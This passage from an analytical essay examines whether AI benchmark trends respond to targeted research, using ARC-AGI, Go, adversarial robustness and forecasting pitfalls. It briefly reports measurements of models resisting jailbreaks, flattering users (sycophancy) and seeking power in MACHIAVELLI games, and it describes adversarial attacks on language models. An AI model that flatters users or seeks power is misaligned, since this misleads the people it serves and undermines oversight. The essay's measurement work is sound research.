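The effect of extra attempts is clearer. The preview made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the expensive one, and the extra attempts raised its score by 12 points. ARC Prize later estimated that the expensive run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% for less than $12 per puzzle, so the heavy spending brought that level of performance forward by at most about a year.

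People with small budgets made progress too. ARC Prize's 2024 contest gave entrants little compute and no access to commercial models, and the best score on its hidden puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. Several leading teams briefly retrained their models on the examples in each puzzle before trying to solve it. These teams worked specifically on ARC-AGI, so their gains are better evidence that targeted research helps than o3's are.

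ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, with puzzles chosen to resist brute-force search. o3 scored 3% in ARC Prize's May 2025 results. The best score passed 50% that December and 90% by July 2026.

Search can raise a benchmark score substantially without any change to the model. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI-2 at a cost of 81 cents per puzzle. Poetiq, a small company, put the same model inside a program that had it write, check and revise its solutions. This raised the score to 54% and the cost to $31 per puzzle.

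Companies don't publish enough about their training for outsiders to say how much of the rise to 90% came from practice on public puzzles, from better reasoning in general, or from larger training budgets. ARC Prize presents the grids to models as digits, without mentioning colours, yet a version of Gemini 3 referred to the colours that ARC-AGI's digits conventionally stand for while working on a puzzle. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. The model could not simply have memorised the hidden test puzzles from public sources, but it may have practised on many similar ones.

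### Go

Before AlphaGo, some experts thought computers were about ten years from beating the best human Go players. One of them was Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, a leading Go program. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and the following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written just before the match against Lee, argues that people should adjust such a result for hardware, data and effort before calling it a leap in method. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program he knew of. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, more than earlier programs had. Brundage estimates that AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen if it had run on 48 ordinary processors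 and one graphics processor. More hardware took the same basic program from amateur to professional strength.

AlphaGo's strength also came from its method. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's neural networks, without search, could play at about the level of the best programs that simulated thousands of games. Brundage points out that the developer of the Go program Zen and a small team at Facebook were already making quick progress with neural networks. The general approach was therefore spreading without DeepMind, but DeepMind had its own way of combining the networks with search and far more resources.

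The jump in resources probably affected the date of the first victory more than new methods did, as the researcher in *Conversation with an AI Researcher* also thought. Later versions depended more on method. The version that beat Lee used 48 of Google's AI chips, while one from early 2017 used four and was, according to DeepMind, about three stones stronger (a stone is one extra move at the start). Later that year DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without any human games, and after three days of playing itself it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

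In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. But progress slowed after his forecast and returned to the trend only once companies took an interest. Although the forecast was nearly right, it would be wrong to conclude that DeepMind's decision to work on Go made no difference.

### How often do trends break?

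These cases are a biased sample. People remember MATH and AlexNet because something surprising happened, and few people write about benchmarks whose scores rose slowly as expected. Benchmark designers also look for tasks that current models fail, so a new benchmark often starts with a low, flat trend. Some trends stay flat despite a lot of targeted work. For example, robustness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, has improved slowly over years of research.

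The best-known attempt to count jumps in technological trends systematically is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020). It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years. Of the 38 trends studied, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years and 15 contained one of at least a hundred.

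Many of those jumps broke from trends that had never been clear. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 32% of the trends had a jump of at least a hundred years' worth of progress that stood out clearly from what came before. Such jumps made up about 14% of total progress on average, so most progress came in smaller steps. The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate for trends in general.

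*A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%. At one point it supposes that only a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the rate to 8%.

Only two of AI Impacts' trends, ImageNet and computer chess, were about AI, and neither had a jump equal to ten years' progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump bigger than four years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Even AlexNet doesn't count as a jump by the ten-year standard, though it changed what most computer vision researchers worked on.

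Minerva might be an example of a new method changing a benchmark trend. If the largest models had grown tenfold every year from 2022, they would have taken more than 20 years to reach $10^{35}$ parameters. But the $10^{35}$ figure came from a trend that covered such a small range of model sizes that AI Impacts would probably not have called it clear.

A threshold of ten years also misses changes in the rate of progress, which may matter more. Grace found that the rate changed fairly sharply in 15 of the trends, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for benchmarks, a sudden gain is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened with ImageNet.

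The count provides little evidence about whether research effort causes breaks. Grace thinks Cyrus Field may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years, because he kept raising money for telegraph cables after several had failed. She also asks whether jumps are rarer in trends that people are already working hard to improve, but leaves the question open. To answer it for AI, someone would have to list the benchmarks that look flat today, record how many people are working on each, and check all of them again in five years, including any that people have forgotten.

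## When would the problem have been solved without the extra work?

A flat benchmark isn't always worth working on, because progress elsewhere in AI may solve the problem anyway. For example, Minerva, which Google trained further on mathematical text, passed 40% on the MATH benchmark in June 2022. GPT-4, a general model, scored 42.5% in March 2023, so the specialised work got AI to 40% roughly nine months sooner. The gain may have been larger, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data.

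### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case for expecting general progress to beat work on specific problems. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, sees the same pattern repeatedly in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while. Then progress levels off, and somebody overtakes them with a general method and far more computation. Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if computing power were fixed, although it grows enormously in little more time than a typical project takes.

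The methods that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

This is a good argument against writing human knowledge into programs by hand, but a much weaker one against research, because somebody had to invent the general methods too. Sutton writes that massive computation became available and "a means was found to put it to good use". It took research both to find that means and to make computation cheap.

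The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied a week later that people were still supplying the ingenuity, but in a different place. They designed convolutional networks, such as AlexNet, to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks thinks a network that had to learn this itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training method, and collect and label the data. Brooks calls it "sleight of hand" to ignore that work.

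Brooks's example is less convincing now, because since 2020 vision transformers, which have much less of this structure built in, have matched convolutional networks when trained on enough images. This result fits Sutton's lesson, but it also fits Brooks's, because researchers had to develop vision transformers and gather the images.

Sutton's claim is also about which methods work best in the long run. He accepts that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", so someone who needs a solution before a general method can provide one may be right to use such knowledge.

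### Which problems does scale solve?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure which problems general progress is already solving, using benchmarks that claim to measure safety. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, including MATH, and put all the benchmarks on a common scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component. With $B$ for the table of scores and $v$ for the weights, the models' capabilities scores are

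$$s = Bv.$$

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, and it correlated closely with the compute used to train them.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, counting a higher score as safer, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

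| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (researchers use it to study how to supervise AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
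| Three sets of jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to get around its safety training | −28% to −43% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

*Chat models, as Ren and colleagues reported them.*

The answer can depend on how researchers measure a property such as calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, mostly because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration alone had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

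Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to spend less time on problems that scale is already solving and more on problems that scale doesn't affect or makes worse. This advice assumes that research makes a difference. According to their figures, if researchers waited for better models, those models would give more truthful answers to trivia questions but also more flattery.

Research can also move a problem from one group to the other. In the conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues compared chat models with base models, which have had only pre-training. On a test of whether models refuse to help with cyberattacks, the correlation between safety and capabilities was −0.25 for base models and +0.55 for chat models. More capable models were safer on this test only after developers had trained them to refuse. They therefore recommend looking for methods that make safety improve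 with scale, so that researchers can then move on to something else.

One reason to be careful with the method is that a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how fast models improve. Among the GPT-2 models of 2021, accuracy on MATH rose with every increase in size, so the rank correlation would have been perfect, but the trend implied that reaching 40% would take $10^{35}$ parameters. The correlations also come from a few dozen models from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models, and Ren and colleagues accept that the results depend on which models and benchmarks they include. A low correlation may only mean that a benchmark is too noisy to detect progress.

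The MACHIAVELLI benchmark measures how often a model seeks power or behaves unethically in text adventure games. In one version of the paper, its correlations with capabilities are −46% for power-seeking and −53% for ethical violations. In the conference version, they are +46% and +55%. The sizes are so close that one version probably has the signs reversed. Until someone checks, we can't use these correlations to tell whether scale makes this problem better or worse.

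A high correlation also shows only that scale improves the test score. ETHICS tests whether a model recognises moral norms, and a model can know a norm without following it. Ren and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and behaviour. Somebody who stopped working on machine ethics because of the 82% correlation might be giving up on a problem the benchmark doesn't measure.

### The case of adversarial robustness

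Adversarial robustness is a useful test case because researchers have worked on it for over a decade and can measure it fairly well. In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Gleave (2024) put the number of papers on adversarial examples at about 10,000. He also noted that more compute and data had solved other problems after more than a decade of failed attempts, so it was reasonable to ask whether they would solve this one.

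*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which Gleave co-authored, tested this on two families of language models. The larger family spanned about three orders of magnitude in model size. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as whether an email is spam. The researchers counted how often an attack made a model fail on an example it had previously got right.

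Without safety training, bigger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with over 50 times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

Scale helped more reliably when developers had also worked on safety. In adversarial training, a model is trained on attacked examples paired with the correct answers. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, although they used more compute. They were also often more robust to a type of attack that was not in their training. Among models that had already had safety training, robustness on a test of refusing harmful requests rose steadily with size.

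Howe and colleagues found that if both sides doubled their compute, the attacker gained at every model size tested. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage, but only with models larger than any in the study. In his talk, Gleave said defenders had to use orders of magnitude more compute than attackers. He wanted developers to use adversarial training anyway, because it worked, and researchers to make it far more efficient.

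Image classifiers have a longer record. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network classified 94.8% of the normal test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Two years earlier, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported 73.7% on attacked images, the best score at the time. The ordinary network was already good at the normal task, so the difference came from work aimed at robustness.

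Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a scaling law for robustness, varying the size of the model and the number and quality of its training images. The law showed that the previous record-holder was too large for its training budget. With about the same training compute, a model less than a third of the size did about one percentage point better.

The law also predicts that robustness will level off near 90%. The researchers estimate that people would score about the same, because some attacks change a picture so much that people no longer see the original object in it. This estimate is rough because three members of the research team looked only at the 2,629 images that had fooled the network, and the researchers assumed that people would get the rest right.

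Reaching human performance with the methods of 2024 would take about $10^{30}$ FLOP, nearly a billion times the compute used for the best model (a little over $10^{21}$). If compute for this one problem grew fourfold a year, as Ord assumed for the largest language models, that would take about 15 years. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of three every year, it would take a little over eight. Both estimates extend a fitted curve by nine orders of magnitude and assume that somebody pays for the compute. The faster one also assumes that people keep improving the algorithms. Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that the problem needs better methods, and better tests that leave out the spoiled pictures.

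There has been little visible progress since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks their model first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list has 98 robust models, all published between 2018 and 2024. Perhaps the problem got harder, or people moved to language models and stopped submitting results.

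Salvatore and colleagues propose an explanation for why the problem has lasted. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. They estimated that the images an ordinary network confidently classifies as a cat, for example, vary in about 3,060 independent directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one kind of object. If images the network would classify as a cat fill nearly the whole space of possible images, then a picture of a dog is never far from one of them. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the number would fix the problem, but it gives researchers something new to try.

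Robustness is therefore a poor example of general progress solving everything. CLIP, a model trained on an enormous collection of captioned images, had the same excess of directions as the small networks. Targeted work raised the score from zero to 74%, although pessimists can fairly point out that some 10,000 papers have not solved a problem with ten categories of tiny pictures.

### Trends that seem to ignore effort

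People sometimes point to trends that stayed steady while effort collapsed. Funding for AI fell sharply in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods known as the AI winters, but the best chess programs kept getting stronger through both.

But effort on computer chess probably didn't fall. Programmers met at an American tournament almost every year from 1970 to 1994. Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Labs built Belle, which in 1983 became the first machine to earn a master's rating. Several companies sold chess computers and competed on how well they played. In 1989, during the second AI winter, IBM hired researchers who had built a machine that could beat grandmasters. They then built Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov. They designed special chips for it, and grandmasters helped them with judging positions. Chess programs also gained from faster processors, and research on chips was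 growing throughout.

American income per person is a more impressive case. It has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, and the two world wars are barely visible on a logarithmic chart. During the Great Depression, it fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, but it later returned to its earlier trend.

The wars are weak evidence because research didn't stop during them. US federal spending on research rose more than tenfold between 1940 and 1945, and paid for work on radar, penicillin and early computers. The United States spent only 19 months fighting in the First World War. Income also depends on knowledge built up over many decades, and on thousands of industries whose ups and downs partly average out.

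A real loss could be hard to see on such a chart. Suppose a war had halved growth for four years, after which growth returned to normal without any catching up. Income would be permanently about 4% lower. Over 150 years income grew roughly twentyfold, so the gap would take up a little over 1% of the chart's height. At the present size of the American economy, a 4% loss would be worth more than a trillion dollars a year.

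### Are individual researchers replaceable?

There is better evidence that a field can do without any particular person. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, such as calculus, that two or more people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 cases and argued that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science.

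Replaceable people can still affect when a discovery is made. In about a fifth of Merton's cases the independent discoveries all came within a year, but in about a third they were spread over ten years or more. Someone who makes a discovery ten years before anybody else has made a large difference, even if the discovery was inevitable.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree, with 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one at random. On average, 184 apples have two people reaching for them, 61 have three and 15 have four. These figures are close to Merton's count of 179 discoveries with two finders, 51 with three and 17 with four.

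In the same calculation, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, and only one person reaches for each of another 368. Most of the apples people pick are in the second group, and each of those would have stayed on the tree, at least for that round, without the one person who reached for it. One more person would have about a 37% chance of picking an apple that nobody else has. Halving the number of people would reduce the number of apples picked by 38%.

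Simultaneous discovery can be frequent even if most discoveries depend, for a while, on one person. The model can't show how long that dependence lasts. Merton suspected that in many cases where only one discoverer is known, rivals were close behind and gave up when they read the result.

### What one more researcher adds

Suppose again that a field's speed grows with the square root of its size, but that the field has only 100 people, who would reach a goal in ten years. A 101st researcher who works on the problem throughout raises the speed by a factor of

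$$\sqrt{\frac{101}{100}} \approx 1.005.$$

The field then reaches its goal about 18 days early. That difference is too small to see on a chart with one point per year. If half of the original 100 researchers left, reaching the goal would take about 14 years, and if all 101 left, progress would stop.

Whether 18 days is worth ten years of someone's work depends on the goal. If the researcher costs $300,000 a year, the ten years cost $3 million, and the work pays for itself if having the solution is worth more than about $60 million a year. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so ending it 18 days sooner would save about 30,000 lives. Sometimes the solution is useful only if it arrives before some other event. If that event is equally likely at any time in the ten years around the expected solution date, finishing 18 days sooner raises the chance of being in time by about half a percentage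 point.

The researcher might do much more good in a smaller field. If four people would reach a goal in ten years, a fifth person would help them reach it almost 13 months sooner, assuming the square-root rule holds for so few people.

These figures hold only if nothing else solves the problem first. If general progress in AI would reach the same goal in year nine, saving 18 days in year ten makes no difference. Despite its faults, a method like that of Ren and colleagues is useful for identifying such cases. An extra researcher should avoid problems that better models will soon solve, and prefer important ones that few people are working on.

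### What survives a new paradigm

Even well-chosen work may not last. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who work on AI safety, argued that new paradigms in machine learning make most earlier methods obsolete. After AlexNet, most older techniques in computer vision had almost no influence. The same happened to language-processing techniques after Google released BERT, an early transformer model, in 2018. They wrote that somebody who cared about AI safety in the late 2000s could hardly have invented an algorithm that people would still be using.

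But that person could have built a dataset or trained other researchers. Hendrycks and Woodside think datasets, research communities and a field's attitude to safety usually survive. If more people had worked on safety in 2009, there would have been more professors to teach it by 2022. ImageNet supports their point about datasets, since its creators published it in 2009, before anyone knew that neural networks would win its contest.

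They probably overstate how completely methods disappear. As Karpathy noted, a researcher from 1989 would have recognised AlexNet's architecture and training algorithm, so the approach that replaced the older vision methods was itself old. Adversarial training dates from 2014, and Bartoldson and colleagues still used a version of it ten years later.

Datasets can also become less useful over time. Researchers built ANLI, a set of language questions, around examples that fooled the best models of about 2019. By 2024, scores on ANLI had an 81.5% correlation with general capabilities, and Ren and colleagues could barely distinguish it from an ordinary test of ability.

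## How can one tell whether a benchmark trend is stable?

A steady-looking trend can mislead a forecaster in several ways. For example, a benchmark like ANLI can keep producing scores long after it has stopped measuring what its creators intended. The checks below help a forecaster decide how far to extend a trend, assuming the effort behind it keeps growing as before, but they can't settle whether effort matters.

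### Noise and the length of the record

A few points close to a straight line are weaker evidence than they look. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a forecast is likely to be, given the length and noisiness of the record behind it. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by an average amount $\mu$ plus a random shock $n_t$:

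$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t.$$

Shocks in this model are permanent. After a bad year, cost resumes falling at its usual rate but doesn't return to the old trend line. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value rather than from a line fitted through all the points.

A forecast $h$ years ahead then has two sources of error. New shocks add up over the $h$ years. The forecaster also has only an estimate of $\mu$, based on $m$ past yearly changes, and any error in it counts again every year. If $K$ is the standard deviation of the shocks, the typical error in the logarithm is about

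$$K\sqrt{h + \frac{h^2}{m}}.$$

A value of $K = 0.3$ is typical of computer hardware. Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard drives and 0.38 for memory chips. At $K = 0.3$, a ten-year forecast based on six past changes is typically wrong by a factor of about 4.7. The factor falls to 3.0 with 30 past changes, and would still be 2.6 with an unlimited record.

These figures are too optimistic, because good years tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond let part of each year's shock carry over into the next year and found that a carry-over of 63% best matched the errors in their data. With that correction, the typical errors in the example rise to factors of about 7.6 and 4.4.

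They tested the model on 53 technologies by making forecasts from each past date, using only the five most recent yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the corrected formula predicts, whereas the version without carry-over predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Longer records gave better forecasts, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest they tested in detail.

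The real errors may be even larger. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, which is a reason to doubt AI forecasts based on three or four years of data.

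### The scale of the score

Suppose a task has ten steps, and any mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, raising accuracy on each step from 90% to 99% increases the share of tasks completed from 35% to 90%. The table below shows a system that improves steadily, with its error rate per step halving every year.

| Year | Errors per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.6% |
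| 1 | 20% | 11% |
| 2 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 78% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 88% |

Someone who saw only the last column might report a breakthrough in year 2 and a slowdown in year 4.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this kind of arithmetic to explain "emergent" abilities, which small models seem to lack and larger ones suddenly have. They gave models from the GPT-3 family problems such as multiplying two-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, performance on longer answers jumped with model size. When they used token edit distance, which counts the pieces of an answer that would have to change to make it correct, scores for the same answers improved smoothly. When they added more test questions, they found that even the small models got some answers fully right.

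In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

Partial credit doesn't always remove the jump, though. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) had already examined three BIG-Bench tasks where the jump appeared under every metric the benchmark offered, including several that gave partial credit.

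A smooth metric can also improve for reasons other than skill. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes this objection to the Brier score, on which lower is better. Suppose a test has four options per question, with the right answers spread evenly among them. A model that is always certain of option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option a 25% chance gets 0.75. The second score is half the first, although neither model does better than chance at identifying the right answer.

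Token edit distance has a similar weakness. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the metric improved and then plateaued, and was not closely related to getting the whole word right. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also questions whether the metric suits arithmetic. An answer of 9,325 instead of 1,325 has only one wrong digit, but it is useless to most people who wanted the sum.

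Some jumps in benchmark scores may be luck. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained repeatedly on addition with different random seeds, which set things like a network's starting values. At many model sizes, the results fell into a good cluster and a bad one. A curve drawn from one run at each size could look smooth or show a sudden jump, depending on which cluster each run fell into. Developers don't train a frontier model many times over to check whether a jump was luck.

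Plotting both kinds of score is therefore useful. A smooth score can show progress before the pass rate moves, as in years 0 and 1 of the table, but people usually care about the pass rate. If the smooth score has risen steadily throughout, a jump in the pass rate is poor evidence that progress has sped up.

Combining benchmarks into one average doesn't solve the problem by itself. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and estimated how much scores rise with model size. With raw scores, the slope had a reliability of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the slopes for particular kinds of model and benchmark varied by nearly as much as the average slope. Reliability was 0.97 when the researchers instead estimated a general ability from the pattern of answers across all the benchmarks. Many entries on the leaderboard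 are variants of the same few models, so the data contain far fewer than 4,000 independent observations.

### From loss to tasks

A scaling law predicts loss. To predict a benchmark score, a forecaster also needs a relation between loss and the score, which is often weaker than the scaling law.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores were very noisy, showed no trend, went up and down, jumped, or got worse as models improved (inverse scaling). Where a curve breaks in the middle, a trend fitted to small models doesn't describe large ones.

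The same task can also show different trends in different studies. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, gave an up-and-down curve in one study and a clean trend in another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models were too similar in loss, while a study with a wider range of losses found one. The 39% comes from a single set of models and tasks, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might improve it. It still shows that one can't assume a task has a predictable trend without checking.

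Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. If a larger model gives them 4% and 5%, it has doubled the probability of the right answer but now chooses the wrong one.

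In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely models' results on individual school science questions followed training compute under different scoring methods. When they used the raw probability a model gave the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 100%, the correlation was above 0.75 for only about 40%. Marking answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score didn't restore it, although it can make a jump in performance look smooth.

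A benchmark trend is more likely to be stable if the training data stay the same. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), earlier work found that models with equal loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size, architecture and training settings, as long as their pre-training data match. But laboratories often change their data, and in Patel and Han's experiments, newer data brought larger gains than newer model recipes.

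*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a fitted scaling law can cover. Only 13 of the papers trained models with more than 2 billion parameters, and only 19 came with their analysis code.

### Changes to the test

Two points on a chart are comparable only if they come from the same test, and benchmarks change more often than charts suggest.

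FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, with the hardest in Tier 4. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score on it was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that fixed errors in 42% of all its problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, a rise too large for the corrections to explain. But leaving the errors in could have distorted the trend later. If 42% of the old Tier 4 problems had wrong answers on file, a perfect system would have scored 58%, and forecasters would have seen a plateau.

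Something like this may have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about a sixth of the benchmark, so some of its apparent difficulty came from the tests.

A benchmark score also depends on the software around the model. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments through a harness, a program that presents the task and passes on the model's moves. ARC Prize scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard harness. On the same day, the score was 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the lower figure for comparisons with other models. A chart that mixed scores from the two harnesses could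 show a gain of 37 points with no change in the model.

When a test has to change, its makers can run old systems on the new version. METR (2026) re-tested 14 models in January 2026, when it expanded the tasks behind its time horizons from 170 to 228 and moved them to new software. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. If METR had tested only new models on the new tasks, nobody could have told how much of the faster trend came from the tasks.

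### Ceilings and contamination

On a nearly saturated benchmark, going from 90% to 95% halves the failures but adds only five points. Faulty questions can also put the highest achievable score below 100%. Small tests are noisy as well. On a test with 43 problems, a system that would solve half of all similar problems could easily score eight points above or below 50% by chance.

METR's measure has no maximum score, but its tasks only go up to a certain length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR's progress report for February 2026 described the expanded set as nearly saturated (METR, 2026). Once a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon depends on the shape of a fitted curve beyond the data.

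Contamination, where a model has seen the test or something very like it during training, can keep a trend rising for the wrong reason. One can check for it by comparing results on public and private questions. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) recalculated its horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

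Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, five of which METR uses. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects the result mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Whether or not there was contamination, a handful of tasks moved the estimate by 40%.

Keeping a benchmark's questions private, as with the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, doesn't rule out that a model was trained on similar ones. A test written after the model was trained gives better evidence.

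### Breaks in the trend

A structural break is a point where a trend's slope or level changes. Breaks are hard to confirm, though they are easy to see on a chart, partly because the result depends on the start date one chooses for the data.

METR gives three doubling times for the time horizon in one table: 196 days using data since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. A horizon of one month of work was about five doublings away, so AI would reach it in July 2028 at the slowest rate, September 2027 at the middle rate and February 2027 at the fastest.

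People picked 2024 as the starting point because the line looked steeper afterwards, though the choice seems sensible if progress really sped up then. In a model like Farmer and Lafond's, where shocks carry over, several fast years in a row can occur without any lasting change. METR gives no margin of error for the 89-day figure, but for the period since 2023 the interval is 107 to 161 days.

A better test is whether a curve with a break predicts new data more accurately than a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test to four measures: Epoch's index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and the programming test WeirdML V2. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, checked their predictions for the following months, added one more observation and repeated the process.

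On three of the measures, the data favoured an acceleration. The best fit was one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, but only about a year of data came from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change in the trend.

Epoch AI notes that the three measures that sped up focus mostly on mathematics and programming. Laboratories have targeted both, and computers can check the answers, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. WeirdML V2, which did not speed up, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and training has not focused on working under those limits. If this explanation is right, progress sped up where developers put their effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that effort doesn't affect the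 trend.

Joel Becker is less convinced that reinforcement learning caused a general speed-up. In *Straight lines on graphs* he gives three other reasons why METR's line might appear to bend around 2024. The tasks METR can easily score increasingly resemble the ones companies train on, so the gains may be real but narrow. Some of the hardest tasks may suit AI unusually well, for example because the system can check its score any number of times. And there are about 20 effective data points, so the bend may be due to chance.

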